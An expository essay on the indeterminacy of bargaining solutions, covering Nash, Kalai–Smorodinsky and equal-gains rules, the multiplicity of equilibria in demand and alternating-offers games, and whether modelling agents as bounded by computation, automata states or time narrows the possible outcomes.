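# Resource-bounded agents and the indeterminacy of ideal bargaining solutions

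## The bargaining problem and why its answer is left open

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory and economics, studies how two or more parties divide a gain they can only make together. A union and an employer bargain over wages, and partners in a joint venture bargain over its profit. In such cases both sides would prefer many possible agreements to none, but they want different ones. Economists noticed early that these facts do not determine which agreement the parties will reach. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote of the "indeterminateness" of contracts made without anything like perfect competition, and the survey *Mysterious Bargaining* (Usher 2008) opens with this passage. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989), economists for years afterwards tended to think that the outcome within this range depended on "bargaining ability", a notion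 they left vague.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two highly rational people who compare their own desires accurately, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's tastes in full. This description puts no limit on their thinking time, memory or computation. Yet even for such ideal agents, the theory often fails to single out one outcome, a problem called indeterminacy. Actual bargainers are resource-bounded, meaning that their time, memory and computation can run out or are needed for other things. These limits may make prediction harder, but they could also help, since an agent that has to stop thinking will stop at a particular point. Whether that narrows the possible outcomes depends on why the theory failed to single one out.

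### The problem and its units

A bargaining problem consists of a set S of payoff pairs (u1, u2) that the players can reach by agreement and a disagreement point d = (d1, d2), the payoffs they receive if they fail to agree. Theorists usually take S to be convex, which means that any point on a straight line between two reachable points is also reachable. Players can reach these intermediate points by agreeing to toss a suitably weighted coin between two deals. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change would make one player better off without making the other worse off. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem.

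Suppose two players can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. Player 1 receives x dollars and has utility u1 = x. Player 2 receives the rest and has utility u2 = √(100 − x). The disagreement point is (0, 0), and every division of the full 100 dollars is efficient.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced utilities of this kind, which represent a person's choices among lotteries. Player 1 is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and a fair coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing. Player 2 is indifferent between the same toss and 25 dollars for certain, because √25 = 5 is half of √100 = 10. The square root therefore represents player 2's dislike of risk.

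These utilities do not measure how much player 2 enjoys money compared with player 1. As Nash pointed out, if u represents a person's choices, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Setting the utility of disagreement to zero fixes b but leaves a open. Player 1's utilities run from 0 to 100 and player 2's from 0 to 10, but multiplying player 2's by a thousand would not change any of player 2's choices. Since choices are the only evidence for this kind of utility, two people's utilities have no common scale, and it is meaningless to say that one person gains more than the other without an outside standard of comparison.

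### Three rules, three divisions

Nash's solution is the point of S that maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2). In the example, the product is x√(100 − x), which peaks where x = 2(100 − x), so player 1 gets about 66.7 dollars. Rescaling either utility multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same division still maximises it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rival rule in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Let b1 and b2 be the most each player could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement, here 100 and 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient point at which both players get the same fraction of their largest possible gain: (u1 − d1)/(b1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(b2 − d2). The equal-gains solution is instead the best feasible point at which u1 − d1 = u2 − d2. It belongs to a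 family of solutions that Kalai (1977) derived from axioms in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*.

| Rule | Condition in the example | Dollars to player 1 | Dollars to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise x√(100 − x) | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | x/100 = √(100 − x)/10 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Equal gains, raw scales | x = √(100 − x) | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Equal gains, each utility rescaled to a maximum of 1 | x/100 = √(100 − x)/10 | 61.8 | 38.2 |

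All three rules are efficient. Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are also symmetric (if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get equal utilities) and do not depend on the choice of utility scale. Rachmilevitch calls solutions with these properties "standard" in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*. A single further axiom separates Nash's rule from Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

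Nash's further axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the players would choose some outcome from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Nash argued that two people who regard a deal as fair should be willing to rule out in advance other deals they were not going to make. His proof depends heavily on this axiom, as the example shows. Dividing player 1's utility by 66.7 and player 2's by 5.77 moves the product-maximising point to (1, 1). The feasible set then lies on or below the line u1 + u2 = 2, because if any point lay above it, convexity would imply a feasible point near (1, 1) with a product greater than 1. The feasible set can therefore be enclosed in a larger symmetric set bounded by that line. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence then requires the same choice from the original set. Efficiency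 is the more dispensable assumption, since Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, obtained the same solution after replacing it with the requirement that agreement leave the players better off than disagreement.

Suppose a regulation forbids player 1 to take more than 70 dollars. Nash's solution still gives player 1 66.7 dollars, since that division remains available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's drops to 49.7, because the most player 1 can get is now 70 and the condition becomes x/70 = √(100 − x)/10. A follower of Nash finds this drop odd, because the regulation removed only divisions that neither rule had chosen. The opposing view is that the most a player could get is part of that player's claim, and that a player whose maximum is lower gives up less by accepting a given amount.

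Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. If player 1's highest possible payoff stays the same, while the most that player 2 can get alongside each payoff to player 1 rises or stays the same, then player 2 should not end up with less. Nash's rule violates this condition. For example, if the efficient outcomes run in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), the rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If the set is then enlarged so that the efficient outcomes run in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), player 2 can get more than before at every positive payoff to player 1. But the product of the payoffs is now highest at (1, 0.7), so player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

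Equal gains satisfies both independence and monotonicity, but it depends on the scale of each player's utility. In the table, the same two people with the same preferences divide the money 9.5 to 90.5 or 61.8 to 38.2 depending on the units. Multiplying player 1's raw utility by 100 would cut player 1's share to about ten cents. Rescaling each utility to a maximum of 1 is not neutral, because the scale then depends on which agreements are possible, and the rule becomes Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Kalai concluded that bargainers who satisfy his axioms must be comparing utilities between persons. In a related result, Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, showed that a solution that meets four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, must equalise gains on some pair of utility scales.

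Each rule thus follows from axioms that a reasonable person could accept, and the rationality of the bargainers does not decide between the axioms.

### One game, many equilibria

Axioms describe the bargain but not what each player does to reach it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also models the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

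In the demand game both players name a share at once and receive it only if the two shares are jointly feasible. Say player 1 demands 66.7 dollars and player 2 demands 33.3. If player 1 asks for more, the demands clash and player 1 gets nothing; if player 1 asks for less, the difference is lost. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is an equilibrium. But the argument never used the number 66.7. It works as well for 90 and 10, or for 9.5 and 90.5, and every efficient division is an equilibrium. So is the pair in which both demand the full 100 and go home with nothing. (Nash narrowed the set by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible.)

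A richer procedure can narrow the possible divisions. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied alternating offers: one player proposes a division of a pie of size 1, the other accepts or refuses, and after a refusal they switch roles. In the best-known version, each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The equilibrium condition alone still rules out no division. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, explains that if both players always propose a given split and refuse anything worse for themselves, neither gains by deviating alone.

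Those refusals are threats that the players would not want to carry out. Someone who expects to receive 0.5 next round should accept anything above 0.5δ now. Requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, because its strategies must remain in equilibrium after every possible history of play, including offers that nobody was supposed to make. With two players, there is exactly one such equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues present a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which takes a few lines when the players are equally patient.

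Let M be the largest share, and m the smallest, that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses will propose next and get at most M, which is worth δM now. The responder therefore accepts any offer above δM, so the proposer can secure any share below 1 − δM, and m ≥ 1 − δM. The responder can also get at least δm by refusing, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ(1 − δm), which simplifies to m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Substituting the first into the second gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since m ≤ M, both equal 1/(1 + δ), so the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ), with immediate agreement. At δ = 0.9 the proposer's share is 0.526, and as δ approaches 1 the split approaches equality.

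If the players in the 100-dollar example both discount their utilities by δ and player 1 proposes first, the same logic gives player 1 100(1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²) dollars. That is 70.1 at δ = 0.9, 67.0 at δ = 0.99, and 66.7 in the limit, which is Nash's division. Binmore and colleagues show that this convergence is general. However, player 2's discounted square-root utility ranks dated sums of money exactly as the sums themselves would be ranked if discounted by δ² per round, so player 2 behaves like a less patient player with utility linear in dollars. Player 1's larger share here comes from patience, while in Nash's axiomatic account it came from player 2's dislike of risk. Risk attitudes matter again if the players hurry because the talks might break down.

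The uniqueness is also fragile. Rubinstein considered players who lose a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction. If the first proposer loses less per round, that player takes the entire pie. If both lose the same amount, many equilibria return, and in some of them the players refuse offers and delay agreement. Many equilibria also return when players can split a dollar only into whole cents and δ exceeds 0.99. Every division is then a subgame-perfect outcome, because a responder who expects a customary share next round would rather wait for it than accept one cent less today. Binmore and colleagues do not think this ruins the theorem, because they judge that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience.

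### Three or more players

Adding a third player makes the outcome less determinate than either of these changes does. If δ is at least 1/2, three players can agree immediately on any division in some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues credit the construction to Shaked; Ray gives a version for any larger number of players, which he traces to Maria Herrero and Shaked. The construction rewards the player who refuses to go along with a deviation.

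Suppose players A, B and C take turns proposing how to divide 100 dollars, and all three must agree to a division. Each player's utility equals the number of dollars they receive. Suppose also that they all expect A to get 10 dollars, B 10 and C 80, and that A proposes first.

1. If A proposes the expected split, B and C accept. Refusing would bring the same split a round later, when it is worth less.
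2. Suppose A asks for more, say 40, and offers 30 to each of the others. However A arranges an offer that keeps something back, B and C share less than 100 between them, so at least one of them is getting less than 50. Here take B.
3. Expectations now shift. All three players expect B to receive the whole 100 in the next round. To B that prospect is worth 100δ today, which is at least 50 and so beats the 30 on offer. B refuses.
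4. In the next round the proposal gives everything to B, and A and C accept, since a refusal would leave them with nothing in any case. If one of them tried to propose something better for themselves, the same treatment would fall on them.
5. A foresees all this and settles for 10.

No one has to make a sacrifice to punish A, because B refuses out of self-interest and the others cannot get more than zero by deviating. The scheme fails with two players. A could keep 5 dollars and offer B 95, and B would accept because at δ = 0.9 the promise of 100 next round is worth only 90. With a third player, A can no longer do this, because A cannot offer nearly everything to two people at once. Ray's version with n players requires δ > 1/(n − 1). With eleven players that threshold is 0.1, so the result covers even very impatient groups.

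The punishments are severe enough to sustain wasteful outcomes too. In *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000) start from the known result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any division that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, even one reached late. They then ask what changes when players count complexity against a strategy.

Theorists can restore a single answer by admitting only stationary strategies, under which a player acts the same way in the same position whatever happened before. This rules out the switch of expectations in step 3, and three players who take turns must then divide the pie in the proportions 1 : δ : δ². But the simplicity of stationary strategies is not enough to justify the restriction, because it makes a strong assumption about beliefs. Binmore and colleagues, discussing the two-player case, point out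 that a player's strategy also describes what others believe about that player. Suppose player 1 is meant to offer an even split but has demanded 60:40 in every round so far. Under stationarity, player 2 must still expect the even split in the next round.

### Reasoning that does not end

Theorists list equilibria from outside the game. Before most of these models existed, Schelling (1956) described in *An Essay on Bargaining* a different difficulty that players face inside it. One party gives way because the other will not, and the other holds firm because of what he expects: "He thinks I will because he thinks I think he thinks so". For any outcome in the range, at least one party would have retreated from it if pressed, and both know this, so Schelling concluded that the logic of the situation offers "no resting place".

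In the demand game, suppose player 1 guesses that player 2 will demand 40 dollars, and so plans to demand 60. Player 2 would demand 40 if he expected player 1 to demand 60, and he would expect that if he believed that player 1 expected him to demand 40. Every further step confirms the guess, but it would confirm a guess of 10 equally well. However long the reasoning continues, it provides no evidence about which guess to start from.

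Other chains do converge, such as the one in alternating offers with a last round. The final proposer takes everything. One round earlier, the proposer must leave the other player δ and keeps 1 − δ; one round before that, the proposer keeps 1 − δ + δ². At δ = 0.9, the proposer's shares, counting back from the last round, are 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and 0.837. Each change is nine-tenths the size of the previous one, so the shares converge to 1/(1 + δ) = 0.526. Distant steps of the argument matter less than near ones because delay reduces payoffs, whereas in the demand game nothing shrinks from step to step.

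An equilibrium is a set of strategies that are already best responses to one another, so one can fairly object that equilibrium theory contains no regress. This definition guarantees that the players' expectations are correct, but it does not explain how the players came to hold them. When there are many equilibria, forming those expectations is the player's whole problem.

Schelling's way out was to act instead of reasoning further. A buyer to whom a house is worth 20,000 dollars can make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. The seller must then accept 16,000 or lose the sale. But a seller with similar means could have committed himself to 19,000 first, so the contest over who will concede becomes one over who commits first. If both commit before either hears of the other's commitment, there is no sale. Binmore and colleagues make the corresponding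 point about equilibria: for any share a that player 1 can commit to holding out for, player 2 can do no better than commit to the remaining 1 − a.

### Why the three need separate remedies

Choosing a rule, choosing among equilibria and determining when a player's deliberation ends are separate problems, and progress on one does not necessarily help with the others.

The convergence of alternating offers to 66.7 dollars supports Nash's rule, but a different procedure, from 1984 work by Hervé Moulin that Binmore and colleagues describe, supports Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The players bid for the right to propose first. Each names a probability, and the higher bidder proposes. If the other player refuses and makes a counter-offer that the proposer accepts, a lottery puts it into effect only with the probability the proposer named. In the 100-dollar example, both players bid 0.618, which makes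 each do equally well as proposer or responder, and player 1 receives 61.8 dollars. Binmore and colleagues doubt that such an auction is bargaining as people normally understand it. They may be right, but their doubt is about which procedure is realistic and no longer about the players' rationality. Usher goes further. In his view, the theories get their definite answers by assuming a sense of fairness or imposing a process, and confidence that bargainers will settle has to come from experience.

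Players can settle on an equilibrium without showing that any bargaining rule is correct. If custom leads both players of the demand game to ask for 50 dollars, they have solved their problem. But in the example, 50 dollars is not the solution under Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, or equal gains on either scale.

Limits on computation most directly affect the endless chain of expectations, because a player with a deadline has to name a figure when time runs out. If both players demand 60 dollars at that point, their reasoning has ended, but the demands add up to 120 dollars and both get nothing.

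## Models of agents with limited computation

To predict what figure a player will name when time runs out, a theorist must specify what limits the player. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) distinguishes two limits that are both usually called "bounded rationality". In what he calls costly rationality, observing, remembering, calculating and communicating use up resources. In truly bounded rationality, an agent does not know everything that follows from what it knows.

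### Costly thinking and unknown consequences

Standard decision theory can accommodate the cost of making observations. In the version Leonard Savage published in 1954, a rational agent assigns probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent can subtract the cost of an observation from the utility of the outcome, without any new principle of choice. One of Radner's examples is testing artillery shells, since a tester has to fire a shell, and so destroy it, to find out whether it works. The statistician Abraham Wald showed that the tester should decide after each shot whether to accept the lot, reject it or fire another. Under certain conditions this uses considerably fewer shells than testing a fixed number.

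Ignorance of logical consequences is harder to model. An agent can sensibly give a probability to rain tomorrow, but an ideal agent would be certain of a distant digit of pi, because it follows from definitions the agent already knows. Likewise, in the 100-dollar example, the bargainers' utilities and Nash's rule together imply that player 1 gets 66.7 dollars, but a person can know both and still not know the figure. Radner suspected that this kind of uncertainty matters at least as much in business as uncertainty about events, though he admitted that he could not justify this scientifically. Savage saw the problem too. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose a single plan for the rest of life, covering every contingency, and he wrote that it is "even beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way.

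In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) represent an agent's ignorance of mathematical facts by adding states of the world that break the laws of mathematics. An agent who has to say whether a number is prime may give a probability of 2/3 to states in which it is prime, even if the number is composite and no such state could exist. The agent can then maximise expected utility as usual, but working out these probabilities may take a lot of computation.

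### Bargaining over a transfer price

Radner's example of indeterminacy is a bargain inside a firm. A supplying division can deliver a lot of 50,000 parts at a cost of C, and a buying division values the lot at V. Each division knows only its own number, and the firm's management knows neither. Both divisions submit sealed bids. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, the buyer gets the lot at the average of the two bids. Otherwise there is no trade.

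Suppose that V and C are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A strategy is a rule that turns a division's own number into a bid. In one equilibrium, a buyer with V above 1/4 bids 2V/3 + 1/12 and a seller with C below 3/4 asks for 2C/3 + 1/4. The divisions trade whenever V exceeds C by at least 1/4, and their joint gain averages 0.141. Given what each division knows, this equilibrium is efficient even compared with what other bargaining procedures could achieve.

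But there is also an equilibrium for every price p between 0 and 1. The buyer bids p if V is at least p and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks p if C is at most p and 1 otherwise. A buyer who raised a bid of p would only pay more, and one who lowered it would lose the trade. The same reasoning applies to the seller. The joint gain averages p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.045 at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0 or p = 1. Radner describes the equilibria as uncountable and ranging from efficient to worthless.

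Management therefore cannot call sealed bidding efficient without knowing which equilibrium the divisions will play. It could recommend one, but finding an equilibrium typically means solving a difficult pair of differential equations, and Radner asks how the divisions could do this if the designer of the procedure cannot. In experiments that reproduced these assumptions, subjects rarely appeared to use equilibrium strategies, yet they earned about as much on average as the efficient equilibrium would have given them. People who cannot compute an equilibrium may still bargain well, but different pairs in the experiments did so with different strategies.

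Radner saw bounded rationality as a fact about people that the theory leaves out, and indeterminacy as a fault in the theory itself. He thought the theory of the firm would not advance until economists dealt better with both, but he did not claim that progress on one would bring progress on the other. To test whether it would, economists need a model of a limited agent precise enough to put into a game.

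### Paying to run an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let each player choose a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, instead of a strategy. The machine takes the player's private information and a string of random bits as input and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to the machine's run on that input, such as its running time, its memory use or the size of the program. A player's utility can depend on everyone's actions and complexity, so a player may care about computing faster than a rival. The definition of equilibrium stays the same, with machines in place of strategies.

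In their opening example, a single player sees a long odd number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation is free, but should decline if computation is costly and the number is so long that working out the answer would cost more than the extra dollar.

When computation reduces players' payoffs, a two-player game can have equilibria that it lacks with ideal players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If ideal players repeat the game a known number of times, they defect in the last round, so they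 have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round.

Now suppose that using memory reduces a player's payoff. A player using the strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This needs no memory, because the machine receives that move as its input. Apart from the reduction for memory, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires counting the rounds. With 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95 per round, that gain is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ at the start, or about 0.012. If the reduction is at least that large, it is an equilibrium for both players to play tit for tat and cooperate throughout. Constant defection also needs no memory and remains an equilibrium, so the game now has at least two equilibrium outcomes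 instead of one.

### Agents with a fixed number of states

In 1985, Abraham Neyman modelled each player as a finite automaton, which limited how much computation players could do instead of penalizing them for it. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), Rubinstein defines an automaton as having a finite set of states, a starting state, an output rule that gives an action for each state, and a transition rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and opponent's last action. The current state is the automaton's only memory.

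A finite automaton needs only two states to play the "grim" strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. No finite automaton can produce a sequence in which each run of defections is one round longer than the last, because it would have to count without limit.

Neyman showed that players modeled as automata with a capped number of states can cooperate in equilibrium even when they know how many rounds there are. Halpern and Pass doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the automata in these equilibria are large and their strategies are complicated.

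In an infinitely repeated game, equilibria between ideal players can sustain a very wide range of payoffs, a result known as a folk theorem. Rubinstein proves that the theorem still holds if players must use finite automata of any size. The range shrinks only if players also prefer automata with fewer states.

Suppose two grim automata play each other. They cooperate forever, so neither ever enters the state in which it would defect. A player who even slightly prefers fewer states will therefore remove that state, leaving an automaton that always cooperates, which the other player can exploit. Two grim automata are thus no longer an equilibrium. Sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if both automata defect in the first round, cooperate from then on, and return to the first state after any deviation. Each automaton then uses its punishing state at least once, so removing it would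 change how the game goes.

### Thinking for longer than it is worth

When the scarce resource is time, a more useful model is the anytime algorithm, a procedure that can stop at any moment and return the best answer it has found so far. Its answers get better the longer it runs, and a performance profile records how good the answer is at each possible stopping time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build such profiles from a series of separate procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. When the agent has to stop, it acts on the best answer it has finished computing.

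Suppose a dispatcher plans a delivery round while a driver waits, and waiting costs 50 cents a minute. The dispatcher can find a route in three ways, and a better route saves more money.

| Procedure | Minutes | Saving on the trip | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10 | $60 | $5 | $55 |
| Search of the likely routes | 40 | $84 | $20 | $64 |
| Search of nearly all routes | 100 | $96 | $50 | $46 |

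The longest search finds the best route but is the worst choice, because its extra hour saves 12 dollars and costs 30. The middle search is best as long as waiting costs between 20 and 80 cents a minute. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each unit of time has a fixed cost, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus the cost of its time. If there is instead a known deadline and no other cost, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

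When the deadline is uncertain, it helps to have an answer ready early. Suppose waiting is free, but the driver must leave at some moment in the next 100 minutes, with every moment equally likely, and saves nothing without a plan. The rule of thumb alone is then worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 dollars on average, and the middle search alone is worth 0.6 × 84 = 50.4. Running the rule of thumb and then the middle search, which is a simple anytime algorithm, is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.5 × 84 = 66 dollars.

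Stopping early can also affect what an agent believes. Halpern and colleagues consider agents who lose a little utility for each piece of evidence they read, and who stop when they are confident enough that more is not worth reading. Two such agents may lean slightly different ways at the start. If the early evidence favours one side and the later evidence favours the other more strongly, one agent may stop early while the other reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion. Two bargainers could disagree in this way about what a deal is worth, even though both had access to the same evidence and reasoned without error.

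### Deciding how long to decide

The dispatcher chose the middle search by reading a table that cost nothing to use. Suppose instead that estimating the three running times and savings takes 20 minutes, which costs 10 dollars. Choosing the middle search over the rule of thumb gains only 9 dollars, so the dispatcher would do better to apply the rule of thumb at once. But to know this, the dispatcher would have to estimate what the estimates were worth, which also takes time. Whether that further estimate is worth making raises the same problem, and so on at each level.

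In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian reply that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than the original problem. When an agent deliberates about how to deliberate, nothing guarantees that further steps will matter less and less, as they did in alternating offers with a last round, where delay reduced the payoffs.

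Their own solution is to optimise the program instead of the single decision. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the agent's environment. Such an agent runs a program l that maximises V(l, M, E), where M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent may face and V is the expected utility of running l there. In tournament chess, a program that searched every game to its end would pick the right move but would run out of time. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected score. An agent running that program does not have to work out how long to think, because the program already determines it.

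This ends the regress for the agent, but the designer still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian show how to do so for simple agents, such as one that sorts mail with a fixed list of procedures, but they say they cannot yet identify the best chess program.

Halpern and Pass end the regress by assuming that running a machine reduces a player's payoff but finding out which machine is best does not. They consider this reasonable for players with enough experience of the game, and they suggest a more realistic model in which a player starts with a few programs he understands and can give up some payoff to think of more. Rubinstein questions whether a theorist has to explain where a decision procedure comes from. The level at which someone is satisfied and stops searching could be a fixed characteristic of that person, as tastes are in ordinary economics.

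In an unpublished 1995 paper, Barton Lipman looked for a more fundamental answer by working towards axioms for agents who are not logically omniscient. Radner cites the paper as a start, but he knew of no generally accepted account of what it means for such agents to be rational.

None of these answers is enough for bargaining, because a bargainer's environment includes another agent. How well a program does depends on what the other side's program demands, and the other side's designer faces the same difficulty. (In program games, each program can also read the other.) The best program for one machine is only a best reply to the other side's program, so a theorist has to look for an equilibrium between programs.

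### When limits leave no equilibrium

Such an equilibrium may not exist. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the only equilibrium for ideal players is to choose each action with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass suppose that a player's payoff is reduced by 1 if their program always plays the same action and by 2 if it randomises. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, every action gives an average of 0 before the reduction, so a player does better by always playing rock than by randomising. More generally, whatever the opponent does, some fixed action does at least as well as randomising before the reduction, and therefore better after it. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them could do better by switching to the action that beats the other's, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium.

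The result holds even without a direct penalty for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A program that tosses the coin at most T times can produce only probabilities of the form m/2ᵀ, none of which equals 1/3. Players can get very close to 1/3, so there is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty and players choose among finitely many deterministic programs with finitely many possible inputs, provided that the payoffs and probabilities in the game are computable.

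Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, study limits that rule out some strategies. They define a restricted equilibrium as one in which each player does as well as possible with the strategies that remain. If neither player of rock-paper-scissors can randomise, there is no restricted equilibrium. Other limits create a new equilibrium. Suppose one player must play paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half freely between rock and scissors. In equilibrium, that player chooses rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/6. The opponent chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and gains 1/6 per round on average. Without the limit, both players would average zero.

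In a game with a single position, Bowling and Veloso show that a restricted equilibrium exists if the permitted strategies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of them is also permitted. Convexity does not guarantee an equilibrium when play moves between several positions. In their counterexample, players must use the same probabilities in every position, so one player's probabilities determine both where that player tends to go and what the player does on arrival. This player always does best by choosing the same action every time. Even when two actions are equally good, mixing them is worse because it often leads to the wrong action for the position. None of the four pairs of fixed actions is an equilibrium, so the game has no restricted equilibrium. With discounted payoffs, an equilibrium does exist if players can adjust their probabilities separately in each position.

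These limits have much less effect in the demand game. Bowling and Veloso point out that an equilibrium of the original game survives any restriction that still lets the players play it, because the restriction only removes possible deviations. A restriction can therefore rule out a 60:40 division only if it stops a player from demanding the required amount. Charging for computation does not rule it out either, since a program that outputs 60 without calculating anything need not cost more than one that outputs 50 or 90. If player 2's program always demands 40 dollars, player 1's best reply is the cheapest program that demands 60.

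However, a charge can remove equilibria in which the players randomise. Suppose each player demands 40 dollars with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3. A demand for 40 always succeeds, and a demand for 60 succeeds only when the other player asks for 40, so both are worth 40 on average. No other demand is worth more, so this is an equilibrium, although one time in nine both players ask for 60 and get nothing. If randomising costs even a cent, each player would rather demand 40 outright, and the equilibrium disappears. The equilibria in which the players demand fixed amounts that add up to 100 dollars all remain.

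## When players prefer simpler strategies

Penalizing computation leaves most equilibria of the demand game in place, but it could rule out more in alternating-offers bargaining with three or more players. The scheme that can sustain any division in that game works only if everyone remembers who last asked for too much, and an automaton needs extra states to remember this. If players prefer to avoid those states, the scheme may fail, and many of the divisions could stop being equilibria.

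### Choosing an automaton to bargain with

In a machine game, each player picks an automaton at the start, and the automata then play. Lee and Sabourian (2005) apply this to two-player bargaining in *Efficiency in Negotiation*. Each automaton has one set of states for periods when it proposes and another for periods when it responds. Its current state determines everything it does in that period, including how it would answer each possible offer, and it moves to a new state when the period ends. The smallest automaton has one state for each role. Its answer can depend on the current offer but not on earlier periods, so it plays a stationary strategy.

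Lee and Sabourian let players use any number of states but assume that they prefer fewer, in one of two ways. Under a lexicographic preference, a player cares about the payoff first and uses the number of states only to break ties between equally good replies. Under a fixed complexity cost c, a player will also give up as much as c in payoff to use a smaller automaton.

Even the lexicographic preference for simplicity removes unused states, as it does with the grim automata in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, each automaton either has a single state per role or uses all its states during play.

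### Any division, but sooner

Take again the three players who expect to divide 100 dollars 10:10:80. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, points out that the automata in this scheme need only n + 1 states for n players. Here that means four states, one for the expected split and one for each player's reward for refusing a greedy offer. Only a very tight cap on the number of states would rule this out. But if all goes as expected, A proposes 10:10:80, B and C accept, and nobody enters a reward state, so players who prefer fewer states would drop all three.

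The division is still possible in equilibrium. Chatterjee and Sabourian found that a preference for simpler strategies does not by itself shrink the set of possible divisions, because players can threaten to refuse an offer without remembering past play. Suppose C always refuses less than 80 dollars, and A and B always refuse less than 10. No proposer can then do better than to offer 10:10:80, and every player needs only one state per role. C's threat is empty, because 79 dollars now is better for C than 80 dollars a round later, which is worth only 72 at δ = 0.9. But nobody offers C 79 dollars in this equilibrium, so C never has to carry it out.

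Complexity costs do limit delay. Chatterjee and Sabourian show that n players can agree on any given division in any period up to the nth, but no later. Lee and Sabourian say that their paper shares this intuition, and they give the argument for two players. Suppose the players would first agree in period 3, when player 1 proposes for the second time.

1. If player 1 already made the same offer in period 1, and player 2 refused it, player 1 can use one state to make the offer both times.
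2. If player 1 made a different offer in period 1, player 2 can return in period 3 to the state used in period 1, after adding an instruction to accept the final offer. The instruction changes nothing in period 1, because player 1 did not make that offer then.

In both cases one player can use one fewer state without changing the outcome, so the original automata were not in equilibrium. In the first two periods each player acts only once in each role, so there are no states to merge. With n players, it takes n periods for everyone to have a turn as proposer. Given that agreement has to come this early, Chatterjee and Sabourian show that the players behave in a stationary way.

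Their published measure of complexity compares the information that strategies use, not the number of states. As Okbay quotes it, of two otherwise identical strategies, the more complex one sometimes uses information from before the current stage of bargaining where the other uses only information from the current stage. *N-Person Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, a version for players who choose automata, reaches the same results.

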